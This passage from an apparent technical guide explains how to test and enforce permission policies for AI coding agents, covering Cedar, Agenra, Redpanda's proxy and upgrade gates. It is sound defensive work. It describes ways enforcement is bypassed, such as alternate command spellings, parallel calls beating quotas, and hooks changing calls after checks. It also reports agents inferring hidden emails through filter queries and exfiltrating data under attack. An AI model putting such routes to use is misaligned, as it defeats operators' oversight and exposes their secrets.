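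The file tools of a harness are fairly close to this model, because a call names one action and one path. Shell commands are much further from it. The solver code above represents a shell command as text that may or may not begin with certain words. The command's effect depends on how the shell splits and interprets that text, which files exist at that moment, and which programs the command starts. The solver would correctly report that R3 does not match a push written in an unusual form, but a query that defines a push by its usual spelling would not cover that form.

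The test command in R5 shows the problem most clearly. R1 does not restrict what the tests read, yet the query about `secrets` still returns `unsat` because it covers only calls to the read tool. An analyst can account for this by adding a field to the model for the files a command might open. Nobody can compute that set for an arbitrary program, so the analyst assumes that `npm test` might open any file. The solver then returns `npm test` as a counterexample. If the analyst adds a sandbox that blocks `secrets` for every process, the query returns `unsat` again, but this result assumes that the sandbox works.

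Details of a particular product can also make a model wrong. Google's *Policy engine* contains several examples for Gemini CLI:

- An underscore in the name of an MCP server can make the parser misread which server a tool belongs to. Google warns that wildcard rules and security policies can then "fail silently". A model that splits the names correctly would report the rule as effective.
- When a shell command redirects its input or output to a file, the engine asks for confirmation by default, even if a rule matches the command. A model without this exception would predict that R5 allows some test commands for which Gemini CLI asks.
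- An administrator can supply extra policy files with a launch option or a setting, but Gemini CLI ignores them if it finds any policy file in the standard system folder. An analysis of all the files together would include rules that are not in force.

A solver's answer is exact for the function the analyst wrote, but the analyst has to check separately that the harness computes the same function. To do this, the analyst can use the solver to generate one call from each group that the rules distinguish, such as a read inside `secrets` and one outside it, and run these calls as effect tests. If the harness asks for approval where the model predicts allow, the model is missing something, and the analyst needs to recheck every earlier `unsat` result that depended on the affected part of the model.

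## Checking the code that enforces the policy

The solver's proof about `secrets` covers the analyst's model of the rules, not the code the harness runs. That code can still skip the settings file, misread a pattern or carry out a different call from the one it checked.

Engineers can narrow this gap by comparing the engine's decisions with those of a small reference model on millions of generated inputs. They can also write the part of the harness that makes decisions in a language that supports proofs about the running code, or move enforcement out of the agent's process to a single point that tool calls have to pass through. Each method leaves some code that people have to trust, and effect tests are the main check on that code.

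### Comparing the engine with a reference model

Differential testing gives the same inputs to two programs that should agree and compares their outputs. If the outputs differ, at least one program is wrong. For a permission policy, one program is the production engine and the other is a reference model, written to be short and readable rather than fast.

Cedar, Amazon's open-source authorisation language, is the main example. Each Cedar policy permits or forbids an action by a principal (a user or an agent) on a resource, sometimes under a condition. Cedar has no "ask", so R4 would need another mechanism, but R1 and R6 carry over directly. The central decision is simple:

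```
if no forbid policy applies and at least one permit policy applies
then allow
else deny
```

Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, describe how they wrote the model in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The part of the model that evaluates policies and makes decisions has 897 lines. The corresponding production code, in Rust, has 4,877, because it includes optimisations and detailed error messages. They proved that the model has these properties:

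- If any forbid policy applies, the decision is deny, whatever the permit policies contain.
- If no permit policy applies, the decision is deny.
- Reordering or duplicating policies does not change the decision.
- The method Cedar uses to skip irrelevant policies does not change the decision.
- A policy that passes Cedar's validator never causes a type error.
- Every function finishes.

The property about the validator rules out one way a policy can fail silently. Cedar skips any policy that causes an error during evaluation. If a forbid policy refers to `resource.pwner` instead of `resource.owner`, Cedar finds no such attribute and skips the policy, so a permit policy can allow a request that the forbid policy was meant to block. The validator catches this mistake in advance by checking each policy against a schema that declares which attributes exist. The guarantee holds only if somebody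 runs the validator and the requests conform to the schema.

These proofs cover the model, so the researchers use random testing to compare it with the Rust code. Their generator creates a schema first, then data that fits it, and then policies and requests that use the data. If it chose policies and requests independently, most of the tests would be wasted because the policies would refer to things that don't exist. Even with this method, 35.5% of the conditions in a typical run were just "true" or "false", which tests very little. A generator they added later reduced this to 9.7%.

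The same problem is worse for shell rules. A generator that picks characters at random from the 26 lowercase letters and the space would produce a command beginning with `git push` about once in 27⁸, or 280 billion, attempts. Pant (2026), in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs*, puts Cedar's differential testing at about 100 million tests a night. At that rate, a command would match R3 about once every eight years, so the generator has to build commands from the rules' patterns and then vary them.

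Writing the proofs exposed four bugs in Cedar's validator, including an endless loop that random testing had missed. Random testing found 21 other bugs, ten by comparing the model with the code and eleven by testing properties directly, such as whether printing a policy and parsing it again gives the same policy. In one case, the Rust code accepted octal numbers in IP addresses and the model did not. In octal, `010` means 8, so a rule and a request could use the same text for different machines. In another case, the error was in the model, which rejected a valid address.

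Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that random testing missed. Three needed inputs that the generator was unlikely to produce, three involved malformed policies or schemas, and three were in interfaces that the tests never called. One of the nine was in the operator that checks whether an item belongs to a group, which is part of matching. The model has no parser, so comparing it with Cedar cannot show whether Cedar reads a policy file correctly.

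A tester could apply the method to a harness. The solver definitions of R1 to R6 are a reference model for one policy, and a general version would take the rules as input. For Codex, `execpolicy check` can supply the engine's decisions. The tester would have to write the model from the vendor's documentation, so if its decisions differ from the engine's, the fault could be in the engine, the documentation or the tester's reading of it. If the tester and the vendor's programmers make the same mistake, the model and the engine will give the same wrong decision and the test will pass.

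### How Cedar governs agent tools

Cedar now controls agents' tool calls in a commercial product from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), the product left preview on 3 March 2026. The product checks calls at a gateway, a separate service between the agent and its remote tools. Once an administrator attaches a policy engine, the gateway blocks every call that no policy permits.

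AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes the checks that come before enforcement. The product generates a Cedar schema from the MCP tool descriptions and validates policies against it. This catches misspelt tool names, including misspelt MCP names, which Claude Code does not warn about. When an administrator attaches policies to a gateway, a solver-based analysis checks for rules that conflict or have no effect, and the policies are not attached if it finds any. For example, one policy might permit refunds below $100 for certain customers while another forbids any refund below $500 for the same customers.

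The analyser can contain mistakes too. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) presents a framework with Lean proofs for the components that turn Cedar policies into solver formulas and turn the solver's answers back into concrete requests. The proofs assume that the solver is correct. Torlak used the framework to verify five analyses from an AWS service in one working day, and the service's developers use the verified models for differential testing of their production code.

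A correct decision can still have no effect. AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* describes a setting for the whole policy engine that can be `ENFORCE` or `LOG_ONLY`. Individual policies have a similar setting. AWS says the engine evaluates a `LOG_ONLY` policy on each request and reports the outcome, but never includes it in the decision it enforces. A forbid policy for R3 could therefore pass validation, contain no conflicts and match every push without blocking any. This mode is useful for trying out a policy, but someone has to remember to turn on enforcement afterwards. Anyone checking enforcement needs to read both the engine's setting and the policy's.

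Cedar evaluates each request separately, so it cannot limit an agent to one deletion or require an approval before a sale. In 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier calls. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that AWS made Dogwood a separate language because Cedar's analysis tools do not work on policies that refer to earlier calls.

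Parallel calls can also defeat a limit that looks correct. Suppose a rule caps total transfers at $5,000 and an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at once. If the rule adds up completed transfers, it allows all three because none has completed when it checks them. Changing one word so that the rule adds up requested transfers would make it deny the third. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the count also restarts with each new session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. An agent limited to one deletion per session can therefore make more deletions across several sessions.

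### Agenra and permissions that run out

Cedar's proofs are about a model separate from the production code, whereas the proofs for Agenra, a policy language and enforcement system, cover functions that run in production. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) wrote Agenra's core in Lean and compiled it. The core checks each tool call, and a layer of Python code around it then runs the tool.

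Each permission in Agenra has a quota, which is one use unless the policy specifies otherwise. For each call, the core checks the permissions in order and deducts a use from the first one that matches and has uses left. It deducts the use before the tool runs and does not restore it if the tool fails.

With quotas, adding a permission can break a task that used to work. Suppose an agent has to delete files A and B, once each. The old policy has two permissions, in order: P1 allows one deletion of B, and P2 allows one deletion of A. Somebody then widens P1 to cover either file.

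| Calls, in order | Old policy | After widening P1 |
|---|---|---|
| delete A, then B | P2 pays for A, P1 pays for B | P1 pays for A, and B is denied |
| delete B, then A | P1 pays for B, P2 pays for A | P1 pays for B, P2 pays for A |
| delete A twice | P2 pays once, and the second call is denied | P1 pays once, P2 pays once |

The wider policy breaks the first task and permits a second deletion of A, which the old policy prevented. A change-impact analysis that compares single requests from a fresh start would not find the broken task, because the new policy allows every first call that the old one did. A test that deletes B first would also pass.

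To certify that a revision keeps every old task working, Agenra looks for a simulation. This is a relation between the old ledger, which records how often each permission has been used, and the new one. It has to satisfy two conditions:

1. The two ledgers are related at the start, when nothing has been used.
2. Whenever the ledgers are related and the old one can pay for a call, the new one can also pay for it, and the ledgers are still related afterwards.

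By induction, the new policy then allows every sequence of calls that the old one allowed. In the example, each ledger is written as (uses of P1, uses of P2), and both start at (0, 0). After the agent deletes A, the old ledger is (0, 1) and the new one is (1, 0), so condition 2 requires these to be related. But the old ledger still allows the agent to delete B and the new one does not, so no simulation exists and Agenra rejects the certificate.

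Raising P1's quota to two would repair the task, but it would also let the agent delete A three times, twice under P1 and once under P2. A certificate shows that a revision keeps old tasks working, but not that it is safe. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues found the same problem in a task that allows an agent to email a report once. Raising the quota for sending preserved every old workflow but also allowed a second email.

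Python code proposes each simulation and Lean checks it, so a bad proposal cannot produce a false certificate. For simple changes, such as a higher quota or a new permission at the end of the list, an existing proof shows that a simulation exists, and Lean only checks that the revision is one of these changes. In timing tests, these checks typically took 70 to 142 milliseconds.

The researchers wrote 51 revisions to test the method. Agenra certified all 21 that preserved the old workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. They do not claim that these revisions are representative of real changes. In general, a refusal is inconclusive because a harmless revision can also fail the check. They also certified a change from Dyad, an open-source app builder, that raised a quota of free messages from five to ten. Dyad refunds failed messages and Agenra does not, so the result covers only successful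 messages, sent one at a time within one quota period.

The certificates depend on three main assumptions:

- **Calls run one at a time.** Each call must finish before the next begins. Agenra uses a lock to ensure this. A harness that runs tool calls in parallel falls outside the proof, and the bank transfers show how such calls can get around a limit.
- **Tools return the same results under both policies.** The proof compares the old and new policies on the same sequence of calls and results. If a service behaves differently after the revision, a task can fail even though the permissions are sufficient.
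- **The Python layer works correctly.** It translates the policy for Lean, passes on each call and runs the tool. If it runs a call with different arguments from the ones Lean approved, the proof does not help. Claude Code had a fault of this kind before version 2.1.110, when a hook could change a call after the check.

Agenra also relies on accurate descriptions of what each tool does. When the researchers registered a batch tool with fewer effects than it really had, the core approved a call that made an undeclared deletion.

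In trials with the language model Qwen, fixed attacks made the unguarded agent send out a private report in 15 of 20 runs. Agenra blocked every attempt to send it, but so did a simpler guard the researchers wrote by hand. The trials therefore support checking calls before they run, but do not show that the proofs added protection.

### One boundary outside the agent's process

Agenra's interface separates the agent from the policy within one Python process, so it does not protect the policy from arbitrary Python code running there. A separate program is harder for the agent to alter. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes one, a proxy between the agent's tool client and the service that carries out the calls. The researchers work at the data company Redpanda, which has a production version, but they tested a simplified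 prototype.

A call passes through the proxy in these steps:

1. The platform attaches the agent's identity outside the call's arguments, so the agent cannot choose whose policy applies.
2. A connector translates the call into an action, a resource and the data fields involved.
3. The proxy evaluates two sets of Cedar rules. The data owner's rules set the most that any agent may do, and the rules for the individual agent can only narrow this. The result is to deny the call, hold it for approval or permit it.
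4. If the call is permitted, the proxy can narrow it, for example by adding a condition to a database query.
5. The service carries out the call, using a credential that the proxy keeps from the agent.
6. The proxy removes forbidden records and fields from the response and passes the rest to the agent.

Fewer routes need checking if only the proxy holds the credential for pushing to the shared repository. The repository then rejects any push from the agent's shell, however the agent writes the command. To check R3, a tester has to test the proxy's push operation and confirm that the agent cannot reach another copy of the credential, but no longer has to find every spelling of `git push` that a text pattern might miss.

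Millstone and colleagues first tested whether the prototype followed their model of how the rules should combine. These tests caught all 23 planted faults that changed its behaviour. They then ran 71 tasks on simulated versions of two business applications, Jira and ServiceNow, with four models from Anthropic and OpenAI, for a total of 3,621 trials across all the configurations they compared. A trial failed on security if protected data reached the model, a protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden change took place.

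| Outcome | No rules in the prompt, no proxy | Six rules in the prompt | Six rules and the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Requested task completed | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |

The written rules led the agents to disclose less in their answers but barely changed what they read. Adding the proxy reduced security failures by 57.4 percentage points in the raw figures. Many tasks were variants of the same scenario, and counting each scenario equally gives a reduction of 41.2 points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9).

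Fewer tasks were completed, partly because the policy required the proxy to deny ten of the 71 tasks and hold two more. Only five tasks were meant to pass through unchanged, which is too few to estimate how often the proxy would obstruct ordinary work.

The benchmark also exposed a fault that the earlier tests had not covered. In 116 trials of the main comparison, the simulated service mishandled queries after the proxy had added conditions to them, and in 65 of those trials it returned records from a wider search than intended. Excluding these trials changes the reduction only slightly, to 40.5 points. But even when the proxy sends the right request, it depends on the service to carry it out correctly.

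### What a tool boundary cannot see

A boundary that receives only tool calls lacks much of their context. If a user writes "don't push" in the conversation, a proxy with fixed rules doesn't receive that instruction and can't apply it. Several calls that each look harmless can also leak data together. In one trial, the agent could not see customers' email addresses but could filter records by them, so it tried different fragments and used the number of matches to tell which were right. In four others, the agent worked out an exact address from a person's name and the company's usual format. Blocking the search by fragments would require limiting such queries or keeping a record of earlier ones, and the evaluation included neither.

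Filtering responses also requires knowing their structure. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 1,856 tools on popular MCP servers, in which only 234 declared their output format. For the others, somebody has to write and maintain a description of that format.

The larger problem is that much of a programming agent's work never crosses a network boundary. R1, R2, R5 and R6 concern files and programs on the developer's machine. When Claude Code reads `secrets/key.txt` with its built-in tool, or `npm test` starts a program that opens the file, no request reaches a remote gateway. AWS limits its guarantee to traffic routed through the gateway, and Redpanda's threat model excludes paths that bypass the proxy.

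AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes Rex, a scripting runtime that checks every operation a script attempts on the host machine against a Cedar policy. Scripts must be written in Rhai, a small language with no system access of its own, so Rex could replace some of an agent's shell commands but could not run an existing JavaScript test suite. Ordinary programs still need an operating-system sandbox.

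The table compares the three methods at each step of the enforcement chain, using Cedar's engine, Agenra and Redpanda's prototype as examples. Effect tests are most useful for the steps and assumptions that remain trusted.

| Step | Differential testing (Cedar) | Verified core (Agenra) | Separate boundary (Redpanda) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | not covered; the test supplies the policies | trusted Python code | a loading failure blocks the call |
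| Parse | tested on well-formed policies only | trusted Python code | invalid rules stop the engine from starting |
| Merge | not covered; the test supplies one combined set | proved: the user's and the application's permissions must both allow the call | tested: an agent's rules cannot widen the owner's |
| Match | tested on generated requests | proved for permissions, except for basic comparisons | tested; relies on the connector's translation |
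| Decide | proved for the model, tested for the code | proved for the running code | tested |
| Apply | not covered | charging before the call is proved; running the right call is trusted | tested on simulated services, for calls that pass through the proxy |
| Left trusted | the model's rules, inputs the generator never produces, and the program that calls the engine | the Python layer, the tool descriptions and the Lean compiler | the proxy, the connector, the service and the absence of other routes |

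## Keeping the checks running as versions change

A passed test applies to one version of the harness in one configuration, and both change often. Anthropic lists 26 releases of Claude Code in October 2026, on 21 days. At least 13 of them changed which tool calls the harness runs, asks about or refuses. The true number may be higher, because the changelog collapses long lists of bug fixes.

One of these releases, on 8 October, fixed hooks written as instructions to a model, such as "Block commands that…". These hooks had allowed calls they should have blocked. Most of the other changes were deliberate. On 5 October, for example, Claude Code began asking before running a code checker it had previously treated as read-only.

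### What can change enforcement

| What changes | Checks to run |
|---|---|
| harness version | the full suite as effect tests, on every operating system in use |
| a rule or setting at any level (user, project, local or managed) | rule-set analysis, the probes affected by the change, and one effect test per settings file to confirm that it loads |
| a tool server or the names of its tools | a comparison with the last accepted tool list, and probes for each rule that names the server and each route it opens |
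| a plugin | the same comparison, and probes for any restriction that the plugin's hooks enforce |
| the model | effect tests with the real model and, in auto mode, probes that reach the classifier |
| operating system or shell | path probes, shell probes and sandbox controls |
| remotely delivered flags or settings, login, provider | scheduled canaries, and the full suite if a result or the starting mode changes |

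Some of these changes happen without any action by the team. Feature flags are switches that a vendor sets remotely and the harness downloads. Since 26 October, Claude Code's VS Code extension has not fetched flags when the editor's telemetry setting is off. Two developers with the same version and rules can therefore have different flags if only one of them has telemetry turned off.

A later release added a variable that stops Claude Code from fetching flags, so each flag keeps its built-in value. This makes tests easier to repeat, but it also makes auto mode ask about or deny any call that Anthropic's server cannot check, instead of using the built-in classifier. The test environment therefore needs the same flag setting as the developers' machines.

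Default permission modes can also change. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a plan to roll out auto mode in late October as the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on three of the company's plans. For unattended runs that had no configured mode and either used a third-party provider or had telemetry off, the default had already switched to auto mode on 29 September and back on 16 October. A job that sets its mode explicitly avoids such changes.

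The model can change in a similar way. Anthropic notes that the entry `claude-opus-5` in Claude Code's list of permitted models also permits later versions, such as Opus 5.5. Administrators can require exact matches in Claude Code 2.1.283 and later. A new model doesn't change the deny rules, but it may choose different tools or write commands differently.

Since version 2.1.335, plugins that Claude Code fetches during a first unattended start may not load until a later start, according to Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026). If a plugin's hooks enforce part of the policy, that part is not enforced until the plugin loads. A job that creates a new container each time is always on its first start, so it could run without those hooks every time. To prevent this, the team can install the plugin when it builds the container image, then check that it loaded by testing a restriction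 that only the plugin enforces.

Checks need to cover the names of tool servers as well as their tools. Until 14 October, a Claude Code rule that allowed a server called `a` could also allow one called `a__b`. Since then, such a rule has covered only the named server, so some calls that used to run without approval now need it.

Some faults are specific to one operating system. Anthropic's version 2.1.111 fixed an anchoring fault in Windows rules with drive letters in their paths. Ishikawa (2026) warned in *Claude Code v2.1.252 to v2.1.258 Key Updates* that version 2.1.255 could prevent Claude Code from starting on macOS 12.

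A script can detect many of these changes by comparing the model, tools, servers and plugins listed at the start of a session with those listed in the last accepted run. Any difference triggers the checks in the table. The list does not show every flag, so the last row relies on scheduled tests.

### Choosing probes after a policy change

If only the policy has changed, the team may not need to rerun every test. Regression test selection picks the existing tests whose results the change could affect. A selection method is safe if it never leaves out a test that would reveal a fault caused by the change.

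Hwang, Xie and colleagues (2012), in *Selection of Regression System Tests for Security Policy Evolution*, compared three methods:

1. Flip each rule's decision in turn and record which tests give a different result. After a policy change, select the tests linked to the changed rules. This takes 2*n* runs of the suite for *n* rules.
2. Run the suite once and record which rules each test reaches. Then select tests as in the first method.
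3. Run the suite once and record every access request it makes. Evaluate these requests under the old and new policies, and select the tests whose requests get different decisions.

The evaluation used a library system with 42 rules and 29 security tests, a meeting system with 106 rules and 10 tests, and an auction site with 129 rules and 91 tests. A program removed rules, added rules or flipped decisions at random, making between 5 and 25 changes at a time. The methods reduced the number of tests to run by 42% to 97%. The third method was the fastest, averaging 1.7 seconds, compared with 12 seconds for the second and 70 for the first. It also selected the fewest tests, because it ignores edits that change no decision.

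A large reduction in the number of tests run can also be a sign of a weak suite. Selection is safe only with respect to existing tests, and the meeting system's ten tests covered only 12% of its rules. Most random changes therefore affected rules that no test reached, and after five changes the methods selected an average of 0.1 tests.

The same limit applies when the owner of the example policy adds R7, the rule that allows all edits. Under strictest-wins, only T6 of the nine probes changes, so the third method selects only T6. No probe covers the edit to `secrets/key.txt` that R7 also permits, so the team still needs change-impact analysis to find it.

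Running only selected probes saves the most sessions when a real model makes the calls. At 59 attempts per probe, all nine probes take 531 sessions, while T6 alone takes 59. When a script replaces the model, the full suite is small enough to run every time.

A new harness version always needs the full suite. All three methods select tests by comparing two policies, and they assume that the engine is the same. Hwang and colleagues list faults in the engine as a threat to their results. When only the harness changes, the old and new policies are identical, so the methods would select no tests, even though the new version may load, match or apply every rule differently.

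### The upgrade gate

An upgrade gate keeps a new version away from working machines until it has passed the tests. It has five steps:

1. Pin the version in use by its exact number and turn off automatic updates. Claude Code otherwise checks for a new version about ten seconds after launch.
2. Install the candidate in a disposable environment with the same settings, plugins and tool servers as the working machines. Use a new user profile and save everything the harness prints at startup.
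3. Run the full suite on the old version and on the candidate, and compare the results probe by probe.
4. Read the release notes for changes in what existing rules and settings mean.
5. Release the candidate, or hold it and record the reason, the person responsible and a date for the next decision.

| Expected | Old version | Candidate | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| deny | denies | runs the call or asks | hold, because a restriction has weakened |
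| allow | runs the call | asks or denies | hold, or repair the policy or the job first |
| deny | runs the call or asks | denies | record the closed gap and upgrade soon |
| any | same decision | same decision, for a different reason | repeat the control runs |

The second row counts as a failure because a developer whose work is blocked may switch to a more permissive mode or add a broad allow rule. This could have happened when version 2.1.259 blocked ordinary build commands. Gemini CLI 0.39.1 began to apply tool allowlists in yolo mode, which could similarly have stopped jobs that relied on the allowlists being ignored.

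An upgrade that fixes a restriction can also interrupt work. According to Classmethod (2026), before Claude Code 2.1.214, a rule that allowed edits in `src/**` approved writes to any folder called `src` in the tree. After the fix, a job that edits `packages/web/src` may need approval it did not need before. The comparison shows this difference, and the policy's owner has to decide whether the job should have that access. If so, the owner can add a narrow rule for that folder before the upgrade.

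The comparison can include calls that have no written expected result. *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (2025) presents *ACtests*, a method that runs the original program under its old and new access settings and flags high-impact changes. It needs no formal model or hand-written expectations. A team can compare harness versions in the same way, by replaying tool calls from recent sessions on both versions and reviewing each difference. Ordinary sessions seldom contain forbidden calls, so replaying them supplements the probes for R1 to R3 but cannot replace them.

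Release notes cover cases that neither the probes nor the recorded calls include. Searching the whole list for words such as "rule", "deny", "prompt", "sandbox", "hook" and "default" helps find changes to permissions, many of which are outside the security section. On 20 October, for example, Claude Code's server allowlist stopped filtering some servers in an organisation's own file if they used variables only in their environment settings, so a server that the list had blocked would load after the upgrade.

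### Pinning and delayed fixes

A pinned version also keeps its known security faults. Summaries of Claude Code releases from 17 July to 3 September 2026 classify at least 45 changes as security-related. Nine were in versions 2.1.213 and 2.1.214. *Claude Code v2.1.223 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) lists four more, all related to permission checks and sandboxing, and *Claude Code v2.1.246 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) lists six. Versions 2.1.252 to 2.1.258 had 19, and the next two versions had seven. Some only added warnings, but a team that skipped updates for those seven weeks would still have missed actual fixes.

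Pinning machines to an older version can make a new restriction ineffective. Anthropic gives a minimum version for many settings. The setting that blocks chosen models, for example, requires version 2.1.283 and has no effect on machines pinned below that. The record of approved versions therefore needs a minimum as well as a maximum.

The best compromise is to pin the version but start the gate automatically whenever a release appears. A team that considers new versions only once a week waits three and a half days on average before it starts testing a fix. When a release repairs a route the team uses but fails a probe for permitted work, it is usually better to adapt the job and upgrade than to stay on the old version, because a leak cannot be undone.

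A workflow that always installs the newest release can run a version that nobody has tested. Anthropic published two releases on each of five days in October, so even if a team tested and approved a version every morning, a nightly job could have installed a later, untested one. The job should either install the approved version by number, or install the newest release, run the suite, and start the agent from that same installation only if every probe passes.

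Automatic updates can also break permitted work. *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.227*, a copy of the release notes, lists a fix for a bug that made every shell command fail in certain automated workflows on GitHub's machines. Only a test suite that includes permitted calls would have caught it. A workflow that follows the newest release should at least log the version used in each run, since the bug may be gone by the time somebody investigates.

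### How long a break goes unnoticed

If enforcement breaks at a random time and a test runs at a fixed interval *D*, the average delay before the next test is *D*/2, or half a day for a daily test and three and a half days for a weekly one. The longest possible delay is *D*. A gate prevents exposure in the cases it covers, because it stops the faulty version from reaching a working machine.

| Source of the break | Gate | Daily test | Weekly test |
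|---|---|---|---|
| new version, case covered by the suite | no exposure | 0.5 days on average | 3.5 days on average |
| remote flag or setting, case covered by the suite | does not apply | 0.5 days on average | 3.5 days on average |
| any source, case missing from the suite | undetected | undetected | undetected |

These averages assume that one test always reveals the break. If each test reveals it with probability *q*, independently of the others, the team needs 1/*q* tests on average. The average delay is then

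*D* × (1/*q* − 1/2).

If a real model attempts the forbidden call in 60% of runs, a daily test detects the break after 1.2 days on average and a weekly test after 8.2 days. A daily test takes an average of 9.5 days to detect a loading fault that affects one start in ten. Starting the harness 22 times in each daily test raises *q*, the chance that the test detects the fault, to 0.90 and cuts the average delay to 0.6 days. For intermittent faults, repeated starts therefore reduce the delay far more than changing the time of day the test runs.

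### Start-up warnings and diagnostics

Harnesses report some faulty rules, but often only on screen. Since version 2.1.246, Claude Code has warned about shell allow rules with a wildcard before the subcommand, such as `git * main`, because the wildcard also matches options placed there. When Ishikawa tried such a rule in an unattended run, Claude Code printed the warning, answered the question and finished with exit code 0, just as it did without the rule. An automated job that checks only the exit code would miss the warning, so the gate has to save the printed output and treat any warning about a rule as a failure until somebody has reviewed it.

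Since 26 October, Claude Code has shown start-up warnings about rules in settings files only once per user until the rule changes, so the absence of a warning proves less than it used to. A developer may have dismissed the warning weeks before a colleague checks the same machine and sees nothing. A new profile in the disposable environment should make the warning appear again. Before version 2.1.335, messages about usage and errors could also replace the warning about a broken settings file in VS Code.

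Diagnostic commands help find faults in the loading step. Claude Code's status and doctor commands show why it could not load settings from Anthropic's server, or why it did not try. One possible reason is a custom address for the model's provider. A scripted stand-in for the model normally needs such an address, so tests that use the stand-in may run without the organisation's server-delivered rules. The tester can supply those rules in a managed settings file for the scripted tests, and use the real model to test delivery from the server.

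### Denial logs and scheduled canaries

A log of refused calls shows when permissions are enforced in ordinary work. *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.27*, another copy of release notes, records that Claude Code began writing denials to its debug logs. Later versions added more detail about each decision to the telemetry, including the permission mode and the classifier's verdict.

A sudden rise in denials often means an update has started blocking normal work. A fall to zero is harder to interpret. The rule may have stopped working, or the agent may have stopped attempting the call, perhaps because a new model is more cautious or the harness now hides the tool. The logging may also have changed. On 21 October, Anthropic added a telemetry event for every call that a rule, hook, classifier, safety check or sandbox had stopped, returned or turned into a prompt. Six days later, another release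 stopped sending it. A dashboard based on that event would have dropped to zero even if every deny rule still worked.

Scheduled canaries make the log easier to interpret by adding a forbidden call at a known time. For R1, the canary is again a file with a random string, this time in the real `secrets` folder. Once a day, the team asks the real model to read the file in a session with the normal login and settings. The string must not reach the model, and the log must contain a denial caused by R1.

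If the denial appears and the string doesn't, both the rule and the log work on that route. If neither appears, the model may have declined the request or the log may be broken, so the result is inconclusive. If the string appears, R1 has failed, but the test has not leaked a real secret.

For R3, the canary can be a push to a local test repository. Canary tests run with all protections on, unlike control runs that remove a rule, so they are suitable for a working machine. They also cover remote flags and server-delivered settings, which can change after a version has passed the gate.

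### When a probe fails

When a forbidden call succeeds, the team should first stop unattended runs that depend on the rule, because nobody is there to notice if it happens again. Attended sessions can continue only if they don't need access to whatever the rule protects. The team should save the version, settings and logs before changing anything.

The team should then confirm the failure with a control run in the disposable environment and repeat the probe on the last accepted version. Returning to that version may restore enforcement of the rule, but the team first has to check which security fixes it would lose.

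Until the team knows why a rule failed, the protected item needs a restriction that does not rely on that rule. For R1, the team can move the secrets to another machine or use the operating system's file permissions. For R3, it can withdraw the agent's credential for the shared repository. Another setting in the same harness may not help. For example, Claude Code has a restricted mode that removes the tools for running commands and limits the file tools to the working folder, but this mode ignores project settings. If R1 is in the project's settings file and `secrets` is in the working folder, the mode would drop R1 and the agent could still access `secrets`.

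The team then reviews the logs from the last passed test to the moment the new restriction took effect. With weekly tests, this period can be longer than seven days. The team should look for calls that the rule should have stopped, on every route, including shell commands and the programs those commands started. Since 14 October, Claude Code's local transcripts have also recorded which tools were available to the model in each request, which helps show what routes were open. If the team cannot rule out from the logs that an agent read a secret, the owner should replace the secret.

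The failed case then becomes a permanent probe in the suite, paired with a permitted neighbour, and the fault goes on the list of mutants. Unattended runs can resume once both probes pass and the control run shows that the rule itself blocks the call.

When a probe of a permitted call fails, the team can usually keep the old version while it finds the cause. It should avoid fixing the problem by allowing the whole tool, because that can remove protections unrelated to that call.

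### The record a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer who did not run the tests needs enough detail to repeat them. For the example policy, the record would contain:

| Item | What the record should contain |
|---|---|
| Versions | exact harness version, model, operating system, plugins and tool servers, with the previous accepted version |
| Configuration | checksum of each policy file, settings sources in force, permission mode, login type and flag setting |
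| Probes | all nine tool calls, with the expected decision, the reason for it and the person who confirmed it |
| Outcomes | date, number of attempts, decision, state of the canary and the rule or layer that caused the result |
| Controls | results with the rule removed and with the sandbox off |
| Mutation score | 21 of 21 policy faults detected in an attended session, and 2 of 3 faults in the enforcing code |
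| Known gaps | no probe for the search tool, symbolic links or hooks that change a call; `npm test` can read `secrets` without a sandbox |
| Changes since the last run | release-note entries reviewed, warnings printed and probes with different results |

The mutation score should appear with the list of planted faults. Someone should be responsible for each gap, and where possible another control should cover it. For `npm test`, that control could be a sandbox that blocks `secrets`, with its own probe.

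The record should have dated results for the versions that people use. If it covers version 2.1.333 but the session logs list 2.1.335, the reviewer has no test results for the current version. The reviewer can also choose one deny rule, ask the team to remove it in the disposable environment, and watch the suite run. At least one probe should fail, and its entry in the record should name the removed rule.
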